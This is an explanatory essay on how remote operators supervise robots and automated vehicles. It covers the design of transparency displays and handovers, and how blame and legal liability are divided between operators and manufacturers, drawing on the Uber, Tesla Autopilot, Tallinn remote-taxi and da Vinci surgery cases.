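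Newer experiments still mostly study supervision. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) examined whether operators should decide for themselves how much information to see. In the experiment, 73 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 simulated missions. The researchers based their sample size on the benefit of transparency in their earlier studies, which was a little under half a standard deviation. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) gave 30 participants several drone-control tasks at once, with help from explainable AI, and varied their workload. They described the effectiveness of such help during multitasking as still underexplored.

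The simulated machines in these experiments can also make errors far more often than a deployed robot should. If the agent in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues had been wrong once in 1,000 missions, a participant would have had about a 98% chance of completing all 24 missions without seeing an error. Researchers need frequent errors to measure anything in a short experiment, but frequent errors also keep people alert. A display that helps an operator catch errors when they occur in three of every eight missions may not help her catch one that occurs once in 1,000, after weeks in which the robot was always right.

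### Before the task

An operator has the most time to learn about a robot before she starts work. She needs to know both its strengths and its weaknesses so that she can predict when she will have to step in. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's joint performance with it in a task that required continuous control. A warehouse could do something similar by showing new operators recordings of its robot failing to detect glass doors or misjudging shiny floors.

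Operators in training should learn the outcome of each case they practice on. A trainee who judges 50 recorded requests for help and learns after each one what happened can discover, for example, that the robot is usually right about cones but often wrong about hand signals. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations may be most useful in this kind of training, although nobody has shown this for robot operators. Recorded cases can also include many rare failures that an operator might not otherwise see for months.

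Training can become outdated. If a software update fixes a robot's recognition of hand signals but makes it worse at recognising cones, an operator who knew when to trust the old version will check the wrong things. A company should tell operators how a robot's weaknesses will change before installing an update.

### During the task

An operator who reads 240 words a minute needs 10 seconds to read a 40-word explanation, and in that time a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 metres. If she can understand an icon in one second, the robot travels only 1.5 metres. A short display therefore seems better than a full explanation when she has to act within seconds and the robot keeps moving while she reads.

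The experiments support keeping the display short, but not limiting it to the robot's status. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a single confidence figure worked about as well as an explanation. But participants with the supply robot benefited from its predictions, shown as icons, and RoboLeader's reason helped people until it became too detailed. A useful display might give a very short explanation by showing a blocked path, the robot's planned way round it and a warning that it is unsure.

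None of these experiments compared a short display with a full explanation when an operator had a few seconds to take over a moving robot, so the case for short displays in an emergency rests partly on reading speed and common sense. Showing the robot's confidence may not help, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that confidence figures made no significant difference on average. A figure of 95% is also misleading if the robot is right only 70% of the times it shows that figure.

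In direct teleoperation, the operator often needs to notice the machine as little as possible. van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish "seeing into" a machine, which means observing how it works, from "seeing through" it, which means perceiving the remote place as if the machine weren't there. A surgeon sewing a blood vessel needs to see through the robot, and an on-screen explanation of its motor control would block part of her view. But she needs to know when the video is delayed. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* cites work on interfaces that help an operator judge how reliable the network is.

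Under shared control, the operator needs to know what the machine is adding to her command, and touch may convey this better than text. The mini-review describes one robot that pushes back through the controls as it gets closer to obstacles. Another helps a person carry an object when she can't see the way, using a belt that lets her feel nearby obstacles. A similar push on a joystick could show an operator that the machine is steering against her command, though she might mistake it for a fault.

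The display should also make clear who has control, particularly when the robot can hand control back to the operator. She can easily miss a change in a small corner icon, so a robot arm holding a heavy pipe should keep holding it until she confirms that she has taken over. In that case, a safe handover protects people better than an explanation of why the robot was about to stop.

Remote assistance leaves more time for explanation because the robot can often wait. An excavator in the mini-review requests an operator's help when its chance of success is low. If it has safely stopped digging, the operator can take half a minute to learn that it may have struck a pipe. Someone helping a robotaxi that is blocking a junction has less time and may have other cars waiting.

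Letting operators change the machine's plan may help too. In three experiments on AI advice, *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* found that people who could adjust a recommendation trusted and understood the system more and followed its recommendations more often. Explanations helped participants retrace the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex. Following recommendations more often helps only when they are right, so a robot company would still have to test whether its operators catch bad ones.

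### After the task

A long explanation is much less of a burden once the robot has stopped. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) distinguish transparency that helps a person calibrate trust during use from traceability, which helps investigators afterwards. A display designed for the operator can be poor evidence. For example, if an icon disappears after three seconds, investigators have nothing to examine unless the system recorded when it appeared.

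The record should include what the operator saw. If a robot detected a cyclist but the warning appeared behind another window, an investigator who had only the log of the robot's detections could conclude that the operator ignored a clear warning. To find the real cause, the investigator would also need the screen layout, the delay and the operator's commands, all timed by the same clock.

Operators can also learn from reviewing their own decisions. A driver who steers a robot into a wall finds out immediately, but a remote helper may close a request and never learn whether her answer was right. A company could send her short replays of what happened next, especially when she and the robot had disagreed. The replays should include cases that ended well, or she may become too cautious and start rejecting good actions.

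### What variable-autonomy research is missing

Operators have the most to keep track of when a robot's level of autonomy changes during a task. Research on these robots has neglected explanations, so Methnani's survey proposes that designers start with the shared mission of the person and robot, then work out who needs information, what they need, why they need it and how to provide it. For example, if a search robot drives itself when its radio link fails, the operator might need to know in advance where it will go, and an engineer might later need to know why it classified the link as too weak.

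Other reviews found weak evidence on how operators experience these changes. Reinmund and colleagues reported a "sheer absence of qualitative evidence" about people's experiences with variable-autonomy robots. Interviews could reveal, for example, that operators have taped over a warning light because it flashes all day. Measuring average response time would probably miss this.

The mini-review adds that researchers studying these robots still measure mental workload mainly with questionnaires. An operator can use these to report how tiring a task felt, but not to report warnings she never noticed. Eye tracking and response times would help show whether a display takes her attention away from the robot.

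An experiment that would settle most of this would be expensive. Operators would supervise a reliable robot for several hours with no explanation, a short display or a full explanation, and the robot would then fail once without warning. Researchers would record who took over in time, who took over needlessly and what happened afterwards. If a display raised the share of operators who caught the failure from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing a single type of failure would therefore take about 270 people, several times as many as in most of the recent operator studies.

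## Who answers when operator and machine act together?

An operator who misses a robot's only failure in months may still get most of the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident she had little control over, and this protects the technology.

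### Why the nearest human gets the blame

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the computers handed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its own reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

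French investigators cited the aircraft's feedback to the crew as well as the crew's training and responses, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also explains how certification rules can leave only the pilot to blame. Under the standard, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the pilot then can't cope. People are bad at sudden takeovers, but no certificate covers the pilot and the software together.

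Elish's claim is limited to public blame, mainly in the United States, and does not cover legal liability. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, and offers a counterexample in the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose overdoses newspapers attributed to a computer error. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was also their patients' pain.

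A case supports the claim if the operator was blamed as though they had more control than they did, and someone with more control than the operator escaped blame. By this test, two fatal car crashes only partly support the claim.

### The Uber test car

In 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might file charges against the car's safety driver.

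In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

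Uber's choices had made the driver the last safeguard. The company had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. When that software detected an emergency, it delayed its response by one second to avoid braking for false alarms. At 39 miles per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in that time. Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

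Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020, they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

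The prosecutions fit Elish's claim quite well. Uber decided how the car braked, how many people sat in it and how closely to supervise them, but only its employee got a criminal record. However, she had much more control than the Air France pilots, with a brake pedal, a steering wheel and, if she had been watching the road, probably enough time to use them. Experiments on vigilance suggest even a conscientious driver would have struggled to concentrate for a whole shift, but that doesn't excuse looking at a phone.

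The official inquiry also found failures at the company. These were spread over many people and decisions, which makes them hard to prosecute. The driver deserved some of the blame, but the criminal courts dealt only with her part of the failure.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously hurt.

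The facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. He also said he had understood before the crash that responding to stop signs was his job.

Other facts counted against Tesla. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on this road. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but did not sound a warning or brake. In three months, it had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict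 his use of the feature.

In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, Fortune (2025) reported.

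Tesla's defence was close to what Elish would predict. The company said the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and "was caused by a distracted driver". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the same approach had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. In *Benavides*, the victim was a bystander for the first time. She had never chosen to rely on Autopilot, which may have made the jury more willing to look beyond the driver.

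The verdict is evidence against a strong version of Elish's claim, because the jury blamed the manufacturer even though the driver had admitted his mistake. McGee was also a poor example of an operator with little control, since he was pressing the accelerator. Both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But Tesla had more control in the preceding months, when it could have changed where Autopilot worked and what happened after a strikeout. How a jury should divide the blame depends heavily on which period it considers.

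Tesla still has a serious argument about causation. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. One of them, Missy Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent. Research on supervision makes this plausible, but it is hard to prove for one driver in a single crash.

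Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no car in the world could have prevented the 2019 crash. The plaintiffs had said the car needed to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, check the driver's attention with a camera, and brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that such automatic braking could make a car brake for hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. That is a fair objection to the braking feature, but it doesn't apply to the other two.

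The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. That cut would lower the punitive damages from $200 million to roughly $128 million.

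In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety claims misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the court does so, the case will look much more like a moral crumple zone.

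### What makes human control meaningful

Both cars had a person in the driver's seat, so having a human present isn't enough for control. Philosophers and engineers call what else is needed "meaningful human control", a term from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) restates. In both conditions, the "system" includes the people as well as the machine.

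- **Tracking:** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** At least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, its capabilities and its possible effects.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with temperature but not humidity. McGee's car responded to his foot on the accelerator but not to the people ahead, the strongest reason for stopping, even though it had detected a pedestrian.

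Suppose an operator drives a street sweeper from an office across town. When she sees a man step off the kerb, she brakes and the sweeper stops. It has responded to her reason for braking, so it satisfies the tracking condition. If the man steps out outside the cameras' view, the sweeper follows her last command and hits him. Direct teleoperation can therefore fail the tracking condition even when the robot does exactly what the operator tells it. Tracing requires someone to know about the blind spot and understand that a person could be in it.

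Suppose a nurse is rushing a patient to surgery in a powered hospital bed whose software corrects her steering to avoid obstacles. When she steers into a hanging curtain, the software classifies it as a wall and brakes. The bed has responded to its designer's reason, avoiding collisions, when the patient's need for surgery mattered more. An override button would let it respond to the nurse's reason. The nurse doesn't know how the software classifies curtains, and the engineer who does isn't there, but training her to expect this error could be enough to satisfy tracing.

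The tracing condition offers operators little protection by itself. It requires only that one person understand the system, and that person can be an engineer who left hours earlier. A company could satisfy it and still blame an operator who didn't know what the robot would do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the company can't fairly blame the sweeper's operator for a blind spot that it never told her about and that she couldn't remove. Methnani and colleagues similarly ask that the person to whom an action is traced be aware of the responsibility and accept it.

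They also require the system to have an explicit set of situations in which it may operate, defined by moral as well as technical considerations, and the AI to stay within it. Tesla's manual described limits for automatic steering, but the car did not enforce them.

Critics quoted by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that meaningful human control is poorly defined and gives designers little practical guidance. In the hospital bed example, the nurse, the patient and the designer may have conflicting reasons, and the tracking condition doesn't determine whose should count. The conditions are more useful for finding out what an operator lacked than for dividing damages between the operator and a manufacturer.

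### Remote drivers in Estonia and Germany

Tallinn has fewer than ten remotely driven taxis, and the service is almost a year old. *Esimene kaugjuhitava takso avarii tõi taas esile vastutuse küsimuse*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, describes the taxis' first collision, in July 2026. The light turned red as the taxi approached a junction, and it stopped on the pedestrian crossing. The remote driver then decided to continue and accelerated. Cars in the other lanes gave way, but they blocked the view of a driver in the bus lane, whose vehicle collided with the taxi.

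Estonian law treats a remote driver like a driver at the wheel, and it didn't need to be changed to allow remote driving. The taxi company, Bliq, said that its technology had worked correctly and that human error caused the crash. A company shifting blame for a technical failure onto its driver would say the same. But according to the police, the driver chose to move off against a red light, and treating remote drivers like other drivers seems fair when they really have control.

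It is harder to apply when something breaks. Albert Linntam, a lawyer quoted by ERR, asks what would happen if an unforeseeable fault caused a crash, and says that everything depends on what the driver should have done differently. If the video froze for two seconds, the answer might be "nothing". The driver would have a good defence, but the victim would have to seek compensation from another person or company.

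Germany's remote-driving ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows remote driving only in approved areas and treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver. Under German traffic law, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The remote operator, as driver, is also liable unless he shows that he was not at fault.

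In the frozen video case, a victim in Germany could claim from the keeper without proving whether the network, the software or the driver had failed. The company and its suppliers could argue about that later. This is much better for the victim and reduces the pressure to find a guilty operator. But strict liability doesn't require the company to explain the failure, so a regulator still has to make it do so.

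### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the car, called the "user-in-charge", normally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the vehicle behaves. The user still has duties, such as taking over when the car issues a valid request. On trips without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on responsibilities for the journey. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

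The Act's protection applies only while a vehicle is driving autonomously, with no individual controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. It would therefore not apply to a remotely driven taxi like the one in Tallinn, McGee's Tesla or the Uber test car. People who have to supervise an imperfect machine get no immunity, even though they are the most at risk of becoming crumple zones.

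The Act does help them in another way, by creating offences for marketing that would mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when it can't. Before McGee bought his Tesla, the company released a video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but he said he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving without using their hands.

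### The EU's new product liability rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product causes death, injury or certain other damage. The new directive explicitly counts software, and therefore AI systems, as products. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced after sale by a software update under its control.

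The directive makes it easier to prove a claim about a complicated robot. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

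When a machine and its operator both contribute to an accident, the directive also leads to a different result from the one in Florida. Suppose an injured pedestrian is owed €1 million, and a court considers the remote driver 67% responsible and defective software 33%. If the software's maker owed only its own share, as Tesla did for compensatory damages, it would pay €330,000. Under the directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim, so the maker could have to pay the whole €1 million and then try to recover part of it from the driver or her employer. The court can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault.

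The directive covers defective products, not careless operators. Claims against a remote driver or her employer still fall under national law, so who is liable will continue to vary between countries.

### Surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers

Liability in robotic surgery usually depends on the kind of failure. A surgeon can be liable for careless use, a hospital for its employees' actions and for poor training or maintenance, and the manufacturer for a defect or an inadequate warning. If an instrument burns an artery, the cause could be the surgeon's movement, worn insulation that the hospital should have noticed, insulation that the manufacturer made too thin, or some combination of these.

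The manufacturer of a surgical robot can have a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. In 2008, a surgeon in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Taylor had serious complications and died four years later. The claim against the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, went to trial, and the jury sided with the company. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital too.

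The hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and how much practice they need, so it has to know the risks. This fits the idea that responsibility should match authority. A hospital can assess a surgeon's inexperience better than the surgeon can, and unlike the manufacturer, it can stop him from operating. Remote surgery may involve two hospitals and a network provider, which should agree in advance who checks the connection and who takes over if it fails.

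### What a log must record

None of these rules works well if nobody can tell what the operator did and what the machine did. The log from McGee's Tesla recorded many details, including his speed and the objects the car had detected. Both sides agreed that he had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20%, but they disagreed about whether that had disabled the automatic emergency brake. The log also recorded that Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, but not why.

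A log that separates operator error from machine error would have to answer at least the questions in this table.

| Question | What the log must record | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled what? | The state of each function, every change and its cause | Assuming that a brake was available when it had switched off |
| What could the operator see? | The pictures and warnings on her screen, and when they appeared | Treating a frozen picture as inattention |
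| What did she command? | Her movements of the controls, before any processing | Blaming her for a movement the software added |
| What did the machine change? | The command after mixing and filtering, and the robot's actual movement | Blaming her for a command the software blocked |
| What happened earlier? | Past warnings, misuse, faults and updates | Judging only the last few seconds |

A single time missing from the log can shift blame to the operator. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a remotely driven robot and its camera records him at 0 seconds. The picture reaches the operator's screen at 0.6 seconds, and she presses the brake at 1.4 seconds, a quick reaction of 0.8 seconds. If the log doesn't record when the picture appeared on her screen, she seems to have taken 1.4 seconds to react. At 5 metres per second, the robot travels 3 metres during the 0.6-second delay, which could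 determine whether it stops in time or hits him.

The company that built the robot often holds the log, which can lead to a separate dispute. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data from the car. According to Tesla's motion, the judge rejected the claim that Tesla had acted in bad faith, but the jury still heard evidence about how it had handled the data, which Tesla says prejudiced the trial. An independent copy made soon after the crash would have protected both the company and the victims.

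Even a complete log isn't enough to determine how much blame each side deserves. McGee's 23 strikeouts show that he habitually ignored the car's warnings, but also that Tesla had a record of the habit and let him continue.
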